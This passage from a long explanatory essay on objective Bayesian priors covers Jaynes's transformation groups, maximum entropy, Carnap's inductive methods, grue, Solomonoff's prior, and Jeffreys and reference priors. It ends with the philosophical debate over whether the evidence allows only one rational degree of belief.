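- Spread the midpoint evenly over the area of the circle. The inner circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

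In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has an answer, although most writers concluded that "at random" was too vague for it to have one. He thought we should apply the principle to whole problems rather than to events, because our intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position or the direction from which we view it, so the answer must stay the same when any of these changes. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a transformation group.

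Jaynes pictured long straws falling on a floor with a circle of radius R drawn on it. His derivation has three steps:

1. Turning the observer makes no difference, so the probability of a midpoint depends only on its distance r from the centre.
2. A small circle inside the large one poses the same problem on a smaller scale, so the distribution inside it must be a shrunken copy of the whole. This holds only if the probability that the midpoint lies within r of the centre is (r/R)^q for some positive number q. The direction method does not fit this formula and drops out. The radius method has q = 1 and the area method q = 2.
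3. If we slide the circle sideways by a small distance b, the same straw cuts it in a different chord, whose midpoint is |r − b cos θ| from the new centre, where θ is the direction of the original midpoint. Observers of the two circles must give the same set of straws the same probability, which requires r^(q−1) to have the same value at both distances. Hence q = 1.

The probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 when q = 1. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

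Alon Drory's *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) shows that the same three symmetries can produce the other answers. In one procedure, we throw a dart at the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is the dart. If we slide the circle, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes. Indifference to the circle's position then requires the darts to fall evenly over the floor, which gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4. A third procedure uses a spinning needle to pick a point on the circumference and then a direction from that point. The angles don't depend on the circle's size or position, and indifference about which way the experimenter faces at each spin gives 1/3.

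Drory also ran an experiment in which he balanced a pointed stick on the circumference and let it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those falls made a long chord, a proportion of 0.339. His experiment and Jaynes's both worked because each set of equations described the procedure used.

Jaynes proved that unless tossed straws produce his distribution, they must produce different distributions on neighbouring circles. Nobody tossing straws from a distance has the skill to arrange that, so 1/2 is a good prediction for any process that doesn't depend on where the circle is. But Bertrand said nothing about straws, and choosing a process adds information that his question lacked.

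Jaynes himself could not see how to apply the method to a puzzle about wine and water. We know that a mixture is at least half wine and want the probability that it is at least three quarters wine. Spreading probability evenly over the proportion of wine gives 1/2, while spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. He suspected that the problem leaves too much unspecified for any answer to satisfy all the symmetries.

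The method does give an answer for a recovery rate, though not the one Bayes gave. In 1968, Jaynes required the prior to keep its form when a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of success by a constant. That makes it flat over the log-odds, so the ignorant analyst should use Beta(0,0) rather than Beta(1,1). (Harold Jeffreys's rule, which starts from the likelihood, gives yet another answer.)

The philosopher John Norton goes further. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2006), he argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. On his account, a completely ignorant person believes an outcome exactly as strongly as each of its parts. For example, they believe that a side is at most 1 cm long as strongly as that it is at most half a centimetre long. Probabilities cannot do this for every outcome, because the probabilities of the parts must add up to that of the whole.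 Norton's account explains why every attempt to represent ignorance by spreading probability evenly seems to add information. But Bayes' theorem needs a probability distribution to start from, so a completely ignorant person could not use it.

### Maximum entropy

Often we know a little about a quantity. In Jaynes's best-known example, a die has averaged 4.5 over many throws, where a fair die would average 3.5, and we know nothing else about it. Equal probabilities are no longer possible. Jaynes proposed choosing, from all the distributions that agree with the information, the one with the highest entropy:

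H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of face i. Entropy is zero when one face is certain and highest when all six are equally probable, so without further information the rule reduces to the principle of indifference.

We can derive the rule by applying indifference to long sequences of throws. We start by treating all 6^N possible sequences of N throws as equally probable. The number of sequences with n₁ ones, n₂ twos and so on is N!/(n₁! n₂! … n₆!). With six throws, one sequence is all sixes and 720 contain every face once. For large N, the logarithm of the number of sequences with given proportions is approximately N times the entropy of those proportions. So if we cross out every sequence that does not average 4.5, almost all of the remaining ones have proportions close to those with the highest entropy.

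To find these proportions, we maximise H while keeping Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i pᵢ = 4.5. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds a constant for each condition, α and λ, and sets the derivative for each face to zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0, so pᵢ = e^(λi) / Σ e^(λj)

The sum in the denominator runs over the six faces. An average of 4.5 requires λ ≈ 0.371, which makes each number about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower number.

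| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Someone who knows how people load dice might expect different probabilities, because a weight behind the one favours the six opposite and might leave the other four faces about equal. With probabilities of 0.02 for one, 0.14 for each face from two to five, and 0.42 for six, the average roll is also 4.5. Jaynes would reply that this person knows something beyond the average roll and should add that knowledge as another constraint.

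Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a more serious difficulty in 1971. Before learning the average, the analyst gives each face 1/6, so three and four together have a probability of 1/3. After learning that the average is 4.5, the analyst gives them only 0.28, and the probability falls below 1/3 for every average except 3.5. But a coherent person's probability now must equal the probability they expect, on average, to have after learning something. Here that would be below 1/3 unless the analyst had been certain from the start that the average would be 3.5, in which case they could never have learned that it was 4.5.

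Defenders answer that the constraint is not an event that the analyst had to assign a probability beforehand. That is reasonable if the 4.5 is stipulated, but less convincing if the analyst measured it, as the counting derivation shows. The derivation treats all sequences as equally probable, which amounts to certainty that the die is fair. The table then describes a throw picked from a series in which a fair die happened to average 4.5. For the next throw after that series, the same assumption still gives each face a probability of 1/6.

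The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed to another conflict between maximising entropy and Bayes' theorem. Suppose we learn that a throw of the 4.5 die came up odd. Updating the table by Bayes' theorem gives five a probability of 0.59. If we instead maximise entropy again, with "odd" and "averages 4.5" both as constraints, five gets 0.79. A defender can reasonably reply that the average described our expectations before we heard that the throw was odd, and no longer applies. But the rule does not specify when a constraint has lapsed.

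For continuous quantities, maximum entropy runs into the cube problem again, because the distribution with the highest entropy depends on whether we work with lengths or areas. Jaynes acknowledged this ambiguity and used transformation groups to remove it, so maximum entropy also has the difficulties of that method.

Even when the rule gives one clear answer, we need a reason to keep our beliefs as non-committal as the evidence allows. Williamson thinks the best reason is caution. If a patient's symptoms fit both flu and meningitis and we have no other evidence, a doctor who gives meningitis a probability of zero may make a fatal mistake. But a prior of 0.2 for meningitis would also avoid that mistake, and a prior of 0.9 would be even more cautious. So caution rules out extreme priors here, but it doesn't favour a prior of one half.

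### Carnap's inductive methods

The assumption that all sequences are equally probable also prevents an analyst from using earlier patients' outcomes to predict later ones. Ten patients can produce 1,024 sequences of recovery and non-recovery. If all the sequences are equally probable and the first nine patients recover, the tenth still has a one-half probability of recovering, because two equally probable sequences remain.

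The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped that logic could determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, preferred a different method. He divided the probability equally among the possible numbers of recoveries, from none to ten, and then divided each share equally among the sequences with that number. A sequence of ten recoveries has probability 1/11. Nine recoveries followed by a failure has probability 1/110, because the single failure could have come in any of ten places. After nine recoveries, the probability that the tenth patient recovers is therefore 10/11, the same as with Bayes's flat prior.

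Both methods are indifferent, one between sequences and the other between totals. Carnap later placed them in a family. For two possible outcomes, after y recoveries in n patients, the probability that the next patient recovers is

(y + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where λ, which has nothing to do with the multiplier for the die, controls how slowly the analyst learns. With λ = 0, the answer is simply the observed recovery rate. As λ grows without limit, the answer approaches one half, and the analyst ignores the data. For positive λ, the formula is the same as starting from a Beta(λ/2, λ/2) prior, so λ = 2 and λ = 40 give the Beta(1,1) and Beta(20,20) analysts from the first section.

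Every prior in the family treats recovery and failure alike before the data arrive. An indifferent analyst therefore has grounds to reject the pessimist's Beta(2,8), but not to choose between Beta(1,1) and Beta(20,20). Carnap treated the choice of λ as partly practical. Eagle similarly argues that people can reasonably differ in how boldly they generalise from a few cases, and that neutrality between hypotheses does not determine how fast they should learn.

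### Grue and the choice of language

Carnap's methods also depend on the words we use to describe the outcomes. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". In the version Eagle uses, something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 31 December 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Something is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before then, or if it is green and nobody does.

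Suppose two emeralds are each green or blue, and one is examined now and the other not until 2031. Carnap's equal division among totals gives probability 1/3 to two green emeralds, 1/3 to two blue ones and 1/6 to each mixed case. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green is therefore 2/3. The emeralds can also be described as grue (green if examined now, blue if not examined until 2031) or bleen (the reverse). The green first emerald is grue, so the same calculation gives probability 2/3 that the second is grue, which means it is blue. The probability that it is green has fallen to 1/3, although the evidence and the formula are the same.

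Banning words that mention dates or observation would rule out some reasonable hypotheses. Eagle points out that people do behave differently when someone watches them, and that some data series do change on the date when the measuring method changes. The problem lies in what "grue" means, and a method that looks only at the form of sentences cannot detect that.

Maximum entropy has the same difficulty. Williamson gives the example of a person who knows nothing about a certain book and whose language has one relevant word, "colourful". This person gives a probability of 1/2 to the book not being colourful. Another person's language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and allows a book to be any combination of these, including none. This person spreads probability evenly over the eight combinations and gives 1/8 to none of the three, which means the same as "not colourful". The logicians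 Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská argued that a person who adds the new words should keep the old one and state that "colourful" means red, blue or green. This makes the link between the languages clear, but the probability of "not colourful" is still 1/8. Eight combinations of the four words fit the definition, only one of them is "not colourful", and maximising entropy with no other information makes all eight equally probable. The advice also does not help two people who never shared a language.

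Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proved in 1995 that this extends beyond entropy. Suppose a rule selects the rational distributions from those that fit a person's information, and ignores irrelevant information. If the rule must also give the same results in every language, it cannot exclude any distribution that fits the information.

Michael Titelbaum reached a related conclusion about evidence in general in 2010. If evidence treats all properties alike, then a hundred green emeralds that are also grue must support "the next one is grue" as strongly as "the next one is green". Evidence can favour green only if something singles out green as the better property before we observe any emeralds.

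Williamson replies that a person's choice of language embodies knowledge about the world. A community that has the word "green" and lacks "grue" has presumably learned which categories are useful. This preserves Jaynes's demand, since people with different languages no longer count as having the same information. But it also means that anyone who can describe a problem already knows something about it, and that some of the indifferent analyst's knowledge enters the calculation unstated. An objective Bayesian can still hold that reason alone justifies preferring green to grue, but would then need to explain how we find out which properties it justifies preferring.

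### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that works directly on sequences of data. He translated each observation into 0s and 1s and gave more probability to sequences that a short computer program can produce. The probability of a sequence x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program)

where the sum runs over all programs that print x on a chosen universal computer, one that can run any program that any other computer can. The shortest program contributes the most. A million alternating 0s and 1s need only a short program ("print 01 half a million times"), so they get far more probability than a typical disorderly sequence, which no program much shorter than itself can print.

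Solomonoff's prior improves on Carnap's method when the order of the data matters. After 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, Carnap's method, which divides probability equally among the possible totals, gives a probability of 6/11 that the next digit is 0, because there have been more 0s than 1s. Solomonoff's prior can take the alternation into account and favour 1.

The length of a program depends on the computer, which Solomonoff called the reference machine. Fortunately, any universal computer can imitate another if it first runs a translation program of some fixed length, say c bits. A program for the second machine therefore needs at most c extra bits on the first, and

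P₁(x) ≥ 2^(−c) P₂(x)

for every sequence x, however long. A similar bound holds in the other direction, with its own constant. As the data grow, these constants stay the same. Solomonoff also proved that if a computable process generates the data, the total expected squared error of the predictions is finite even over an infinite sequence. Changing the machine raises the limit on this total by at most a fixed amount, so users of different machines will eventually make almost the same predictions.

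The bound guarantees much less for finite data. If the translation program in each direction is 100 bits long, two machines can give a pair of hypotheses odds that differ by a factor of up to 2^200. If one hypothesis predicts an observation with certainty and the other gives it probability one half, the observation changes the odds by a factor of two, so it could take 200 such observations to offset the difference.

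There is also no advance limit on the length of the translation program. We can alter an ordinary universal machine so that any program starting with 1 prints ten recoveries followed by a thousand failures, while any program starting with 0 runs as before once the machine has removed the 0. The new machine is still universal, and every other sequence keeps at least half of its probability. But after ten patients have recovered, its user will be almost sure that the eleventh will not. One more recovery would refute that prediction, but for any finite set of data we could build another machine that makes its user just as confident in some other prediction.

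The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg compares the choice of machine to a subjective Bayesian's choice of prior. Eagle reports this argument and adds other limits. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. The proof of convergence assumes that a computable process generates the data. The analyst must also first encode the world as a sequence of 0s and 1s, which brings back the problem of language, because an unbroken run of green emeralds and an unbroken run of grue ones both become a row of 1s.

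Solomonoff came to see the choice of machine as an opportunity, writing in 1997 that it lets analysts put into the prior whatever they know about the data before seeing them. This helps people who have such knowledge, but two people who have none still need a reason to choose the same machine.

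## Priors computed from the statistical model

Solomonoff's prior depends on a choice of computer, and Carnap's on a choice of language. A statistician planning a study can start from something more definite, a model that gives the probability of every possible result for each value of the parameter. In 1946 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published a rule for computing a prior from that model alone.

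Jeffreys wanted to fix a problem with the flat prior, which gives different answers on different scales, as in the cube factory. The difference is often small in practice. Berger, Bernardo and Sun give an example with five successes in thirty trials in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*. A flat prior on the success rate gives a posterior mean of 0.188, while a flat prior on the arcsine of the rate's square root gives 0.177. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.07 either way. They still find it unappealing that an arbitrary choice of scale affects the answer.

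### Fisher information

Jeffreys's rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an observation can be expected to distinguish a parameter value from values close to it. To find it, we take the logarithm of the likelihood, differentiate with respect to θ, square the result and average over the data that θ would produce:

I(θ) = E[(d log p(y | θ) / dθ)²]

For one patient with recovery rate θ, the derivative of the log-likelihood is 1/θ if the patient recovers and −1/(1−θ) if not. The average of its square is θ × 1/θ² + (1−θ) × 1/(1−θ)², which simplifies to 1/(θ(1−θ)). This is 4 at a rate of one half and about 101 at a rate of 1%, because a change from 1% to 2% doubles the chance of recovery, while a change from 50% to 51% barely changes it.

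The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a recovery rate θ, it is Beta(1/2, 1/2), with density proportional to θ^(−1/2) × (1−θ)^(−1/2). With seven recoveries in ten patients, it gives a posterior mean of 0.68 and a probability of about 0.90 that the rate exceeds one half. Both values fall between those given by the Beta(1,1) and Beta(0,0) priors.

Now suppose another analyst works with a different quantity φ, such as the log-odds of recovery. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to φ is the derivative with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², so

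√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

The right-hand side is also the formula for converting any probability density from θ to φ. Applying the rule to the log-odds therefore gives the same probabilities as applying it to the rate and then converting.

In effect, the Jeffreys prior is flat on the scale on which the experiment is equally precise at every parameter value. For a recovery rate, this is the arcsine scale, where an estimate from n patients has a standard error of about 1/(2√n) whatever the true rate.

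In van Fraassen's cube factory example, the prior that the rule gives depends on how we plan to measure the cubes. If we will use a ruler whose errors are the same size for all the cubes, the rule gives a flat prior on length and a probability of 1/2 that a side is at most 1 cm. If we will use a tank that measures volume with a constant error, it gives a flat prior on volume and a probability of 1/8. Within each experiment, calculating with lengths or volumes gives the same answer. But the two experiments give different priors, even though our ignorance about the factory is the same before either measurement.

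The Jeffreys prior for a rate is also a strange description of ignorance. It puts 41% of the probability on rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, and 13% on rates between 0.4 and 0.6. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) doubts that anyone without real prior knowledge thinks extreme rates so much more probable, and treats the prior as chosen for its useful properties. However, Berger (2005), in *Objective Bayesian Statistical Inference*, reports that the statistician Egon Pearson collected many estimated proportions in 1925 and recommended a prior close to this one. That is a good reason to use the Jeffreys prior for similar proportions, but that reason comes from data about the world, not from Jeffreys's rule.

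### Three recoveries in twelve patients

Suppose a doctor treats twelve patients and three recover. If the doctor planned to treat exactly twelve, the probability of this result is 220 × θ³ × (1−θ)⁹, where θ is the probability that a patient recovers. If the doctor planned to stop at the third recovery, which happened to come with the twelfth patient, the probability is 55 × θ³ × (1−θ)⁹. The constants cancel in Bayes' theorem, so an analyst whose prior is already settled reaches the same posterior under both plans.

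The Jeffreys prior depends on the stopping rule. Sun and Berger (2008) explain in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* that a stopping rule multiplies the Fisher information by the expected number of observations. Under the second plan, the doctor expects to treat 3/θ patients, which is 6 if half of patients recover and 300 if only 1% do. The prior therefore gains a factor of 1/√θ and becomes proportional to θ^(−1) × (1−θ)^(−1/2), which is improper.

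| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(4, 10) | 0.286 |
| Jeffreys, twelve patients planned | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | 0.269 |
| Jeffreys, stop at the third recovery | Beta(3, 9.5) | 0.240 |

So the "objective" prior depends on what the doctor intended, even though the patients' records are identical. This conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that results with proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence about the parameter. Many Bayesians accept that principle and criticise frequentist methods for breaking it.

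George Box and George Tiao noticed the two priors in 1973 and concluded that the inferences should differ. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) defends using both. It argues that if an uninformative prior should reflect how much the experiment can reveal about each value, it should rise faster towards low rates when the doctor would continue longer at low rates. The paper also found that intervals came closer to their stated coverage when each design had its own Jeffreys prior. Both arguments assume that a prior should depend on the experiment's design, which someone who sees a prior as a state of knowledge about the treatment would deny.

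James Berger, a statistician at Duke University and the best-known defender of these methods, accepts that they conflict with the likelihood principle. *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2004) argues that objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, and that the natural frame for statistics is the model. Berger thinks objectivity requires some violations of the likelihood principle, but says they tend to be extremely minor. He is right about the size in this example, where the two Jeffreys answers differ by 0.03, about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation.

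The same problem arises when analysts combine studies. Suppose one hospital follows the first plan, another follows the second, and each sees three recoveries in twelve patients. If we start with the first hospital's Jeffreys prior and update on both sets of results, the posterior mean is 0.260. If we start with the second hospital's, it is 0.245. A Jeffreys prior computed for the two studies together gives a posterior mean between these. *Inferential Models* (2026) works through a similar case in which the Jeffreys rule produces three priors for one unknown. With a prior that does not depend on the study design, the order of the studies makes no difference.

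### Reference priors

In 1979, the Spanish statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proposed choosing the prior under which the data can be expected to add the most information. He measured the information by

∫∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) log[p(θ | y) / p(θ)] dy dθ

which is the average of the logarithm of how many times larger the posterior is than the prior at the true value. Someone who is already nearly certain can expect to learn little, so maximising this quantity excludes sharply peaked priors. Maximum entropy considers only how spread out the prior is, whereas Bernardo's method also considers the experiment.

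Applied directly, the idea gives absurd results. With a single patient, the best prior puts half the probability on a recovery rate of 0 and half on a rate of 1, because one outcome would then settle the question completely. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the whole study k times and letting k grow without limit. After many repetitions, the posterior is close to a normal curve with variance 1/(k I(θ)), almost whatever the prior was. The expected information is then approximately

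½ log(k / 2πe) + ∫ p(θ) log[√I(θ) / p(θ)] dθ

The first term does not involve the prior, and the second is largest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ). For a single parameter in a well-behaved model, the reference prior is therefore the Jeffreys prior.

Two quite different arguments lead to the same prior, which is encouraging. But Ghosh (2011) shows in *Objective Priors* that the result depends on how we measure the distance between prior and posterior. Most of the usual measures give the Jeffreys prior, while the chi-square divergence gives Beta(1/4, 1/4) for a recovery rate.

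### Many unknowns

Jeffreys extended his rule to several parameters, using the determinant of a matrix of Fisher informations, but he disliked some of the results and departed from the rule when estimating a normal mean and variance together. Berger and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose we have three observations, each falling into one of a thousand categories, with two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's rule adds half an imagined observation to every category, or 500 in total, which outweigh the three real ones. The two categories that contain all the data get a combined probability of 0.8%. Berger and colleagues know of no problem with several parameters in which anyone has shown the rule to be satisfactory.

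Flat priors can fail just as badly. Suppose we measure k unknown means once each, with errors of standard deviation 1, and give every mean a flat prior. The posterior for each mean μᵢ is normal, centred on its measurement xᵢ with variance 1, which is sensible. But the same prior gives a poor estimate of the sum of the squared means. The posterior mean of μᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1, because the average square of a quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. For the same reason, measurement error already makes xᵢ² exceed μᵢ² by 1 on average, so the posterior mean of the sum overshoots the true sum by 2k on average.

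If 100 means all equal 1, the true sum of their squares is 100. The squared measurements add up to about 200, and the posterior mean is about 300. The 95% credible interval runs from roughly 240 to 360, so an analyst would be almost certain that the sum is much larger than it is.

The flat prior causes this because it makes large sums far more probable than small ones. In 100 dimensions, the region within a distance of 20 from zero has 2^100 times the volume of the region within 10, and a flat prior weights regions by their volume. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, conclude more generally that a prior can be good for a whole set of parameters and poor for one quantity calculated from them.

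More data do not always help. Suppose a laboratory measures each of many patients twice to estimate the variance of its measurement errors. Each new patient adds two measurements but also another unknown mean. Ghosh shows that with the Jeffreys prior, the estimate approaches half the true variance as the number of patients grows.

Reference priors deal with these cases by treating the parameters in order of importance. The analyst first names the quantity of interest. The method finds a reference prior for the other parameters given that quantity, averages those parameters out of the model, and then finds a reference prior for the quantity of interest in the simpler model that remains. For the sum of squares, this makes the prior flat over the distance from zero, instead of over each mean separately. In the laboratory example, it gives an estimate that converges to the true variance.

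The reference prior depends on which quantity we want to estimate. Suppose a drug's effects on blood pressure are normally distributed across patients, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reference prior for estimating μ is proportional to 1/σ. For estimating μ/σ, the mean effect relative to the variation between patients, it is proportional to 1/(σ√(μ² + 2σ²)). These two priors cannot both describe one person's knowledge, because beliefs about μ and σ already determine beliefs about their ratio. Berger answers that the prior has to be defined relative to the goal of the analysis as well as the model.

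Analysts sometimes want a single prior for all the quantities they estimate. For the thousand categories, Berger and colleagues recommend adding a thousandth of an observation to each, which gives results for individual categories close to those from their separate reference priors. The category with two of the three observations then gets a probability of about 0.5.

### The marginalisation paradox

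In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described another difficulty with improper priors. Berger illustrates it with the correlation between two normally distributed measurements, such as height and weight. One analyst puts a standard improper prior on all five unknowns (two means, two standard deviations and the correlation) and finds that the posterior for the correlation depends on the data only through the sample correlation. The distribution of the sample correlation depends only on the true correlation. A second analyst who is told only the sample correlation should therefore be able to reach the same posterior from some prior on the true correlation, but no such prior exists.

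This cannot happen with proper priors, because the two analysts would be doing the same calculation in a different order. Berger notes that the first analyst's posterior still gives intervals with exactly the right frequentist coverage, and that the reference prior for the correlation avoids the paradox. The paradox is therefore a warning against treating particular improper priors as ordinary probability distributions.

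### Berger and his critics

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published Berger's paper alongside Goldstein's defence of subjective analysis, with comments from other statisticians. Berger's case for objective priors was mainly practical. He described a study of car fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters, for which his team questioned engineers at length. The engineers' first answers were so overconfident that their priors almost never overlapped. Even after all the questioning, the team used objective priors for the vast majority of parameters.

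Berger also described a 1999 call from Douglas Mossman, a psychiatrist who wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. That probability depends on three rates, each estimated from a limited sample. Berger suggested giving each rate a Jeffreys prior, drawing 10,000 sets of rates from the posteriors, calculating the probability for each set and taking the middle 95%. Mossman had the method working in a spreadsheet within hours, and simulations found that the intervals missed the true probability about 5% of the time. A subjective analysis would have required new judgements from a trained expert for each application.

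Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, answered no to all three questions. He argued that the method isn't objective because choosing a model is a judgement, isn't Bayesian because it violates the likelihood principle, and isn't wise because calling it "objective" presses readers to accept assumptions that the analyst should have to defend. He added that the rules for objective priors contradict each other. Berger and his co-authors planned a book of unique recommended priors, and Kadane asked whether the book was based on a principle or only on one group's preferences.

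Fienberg objected that objective Bayes has no foundation comparable to the theory of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, and cited a Dutch book against the Jeffreys prior for a table of variances and correlations. In *Science, subjectivity and software*, O'Hagan (2006) called objective Bayes a "dangerous heresy" but considered weakly informative priors essential in practice.

Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, conceded some of this. He wrote that specialists had known for about thirty years that the prior in Fienberg's example was bad and were looking for better ones. He was seeking good methods for particular situations, not one grand principle. He also doubted that subjective analysts really expose their assumptions to criticism, because a report can rarely explain how experts arrived at their priors, and readers usually have to trust the analyst. Worse, he argued, many self-described subjectivists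 use vague priors that specialists know to be terrible, and invoke subjectivism to deflect criticism.

That last complaint is strong. For the variance between groups in a hierarchical model, one popular vague prior concentrates almost all of the posterior near zero, almost regardless of the data. Calling such a prior subjective doesn't justify it if nobody believes it. Kadane's objection is also strong against anyone who presents the Jeffreys prior as rationally required, but Berger had already given up on a completely coherent objective method. In *Kinds of Bayesians*, Kass (2006) thought that Berger and Goldstein would very probably reach similar conclusions from the same data.

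### Priors as agreed conventions

Berger had listed convention as one possible basis for objective priors, for cases where nobody could show that one method was best. Berger and colleagues later made convention central. They consider attempts to define objectivity formally "generally misguided". They think statisticians should look for priors that carry little information and perform well, and then "professionally agree" to use them for particular problems. Their book, *Objective Bayesian Inference*, came out in 2024.

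Such a convention is useful because two laboratories that follow it can compare their posteriors without having to account for differences in their prior opinions. It also fairly answers Kadane's question, because the reasons for its recommendations are public. But anyone who defends a prior as a convention can no longer claim that an analyst who starts from a different prior has made an error of reasoning.

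Statisticians still use these priors and dispute what they mean. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* (2025) calls the Jeffreys prior a cornerstone of objective analysis because it does not depend on the choice of scale. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) uses three priors side by side, the uniform for its simplicity, the Jeffreys for its invariance and the reference prior for its minimal influence on the result. Comparing priors is a sensible way to check an analysis, but it would be unnecessary if the model determined one correct prior.

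In a scathing blog post, *Priors*, Simpson (2021) accepts that the Jeffreys prior works for one parameter but objects to calling any of these priors objective. Simpson argues that with more than a handful of parameters, analysts almost always need real prior information or some restraint on the estimates. The more moderate *Inferential Models* accepts that Jeffreys and reference priors can produce well-calibrated answers, but treats calibration as separate from whether the priors represent ignorance.

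Some problems do not yet have a satisfactory default prior. Suppose researchers want to know which of 100 variables affect an outcome. If they give every possible subset equal probability, they assign a probability of more than 99%, before seeing any data, to between 35 and 65 of the variables mattering. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compares eight candidates for a better general default against eight desirable properties, but does not recommend any of them.

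## Does the evidence allow only one rational degree of belief?

Nobody has found a rule that fixes every prior, but a single rational prior could still exist. Philosophers have debated this by asking whether two people with exactly the same evidence can disagree and both be rational.

### The uniqueness thesis

Richard Feldman named the uniqueness thesis, and Roger White gave it its best-known form in 2005. Applied to degrees of belief, the thesis is that for any proposition and any body of evidence, a person with exactly that evidence can rationally have at most one degree of belief in the proposition. Permissivism is the view that there is at least one exception, known as a permissive case.

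Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends permissivism with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call everyone on the losing side irrational. A defender of uniqueness can answer that two people rarely have exactly the same evidence. Alvin Goldman pointed out that jurors who hear the same testimony bring different experiences to it. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case, because palaeontologists get their relevant evidence from books and papers they can all read. If such remote differences in experience counted, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have relevant evidence about dinosaurs that a palaeontologist lacked.

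Schoenfield also finds it hard to believe that reason is as precise as uniqueness requires. Uniqueness implies that seeing some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black, while seeing one fewer does not. Defenders can allow a little leeway. If the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.7, someone at 0.69 may still be rational, because nobody can weigh evidence to two decimal places. But this leeway is too small to count all three analysts with ten patients as rational, since their probabilities that the recovery rate exceeds one half were 0.89, 0.72 and 0.32. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, reject uniqueness for a more basic reason. They think that, unless the evidence proves or refutes a claim, there is often no fact about how strongly the evidence alone supports it.

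### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

The interpersonal version of uniqueness, defined above, requires everyone with the same evidence to have the same degree of belief. The intrapersonal version requires only that each person have one rational response to any given evidence, though that response may differ from person to person. Subjective Bayesians can accept the intrapersonal version and reject the interpersonal one.

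One of White's early arguments shows why this matters. Suppose the analyst with the flat prior and the pessimist are both rational and have the same evidence, but the analyst is 50% sure that the next patient will recover and the pessimist is 20% sure. Then six patients in a row recover. By Bayes' theorem, the analyst should now be 88% sure and the pessimist 50%. White asks why the analyst could not ignore the six recoveries and stay at 50%, since a rational person with the same evidence is now 50% sure.

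In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec answer that the first analyst's own prior leads only to 88%. Another person's prior may be just as rational, but that does not entitle the analyst to switch to it halfway. This is a good answer if people must keep the priors they began with. Brian Hedden and others doubt that people must do this, as Christensen did. If they are right, a subjective Bayesian needs another reason to criticise the analyst who stays at 50%, whereas a defender of uniqueness already has one.

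### One rational starting distribution

A Bayesian's degree of belief in a proposition H can be written as

P(H) = π(H | E)

where E is everything the person has learned so far and π is a distribution that reflects no evidence at all. Philosophers call π an ur-prior or a hypothetical prior. If only one ur-prior is rational, everyone with evidence E must give H the same probability. If two are rational, they disagree about some proposition, and two people who started from them and had learned nothing yet could rationally disagree about it. So for people who update by Bayes' theorem, interpersonal uniqueness is true exactly when there is one rational ur-prior.

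Nobody has ever been entirely without evidence, so an ur-prior is not an opinion that anyone once held. On a common reading, which Christopher Meacham discusses alongside others, it represents a person's standards for weighing evidence. The prior in a statistical analysis is different because it can already reflect evidence. The pessimist's Beta(2,8) presumably reflects years of seeing new treatments fail. An analyst without that experience could start from Beta(1,1) and still have the same ur-prior as the pessimist. Different priors in a published analysis are therefore evidence against uniqueness only if the analysts share all their relevant evidence.

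Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, argue that nobody has explained what "the same background information" means without assuming the conclusion. If we treat every disagreement between rational people as proof that their information differed, nothing could count against uniqueness.

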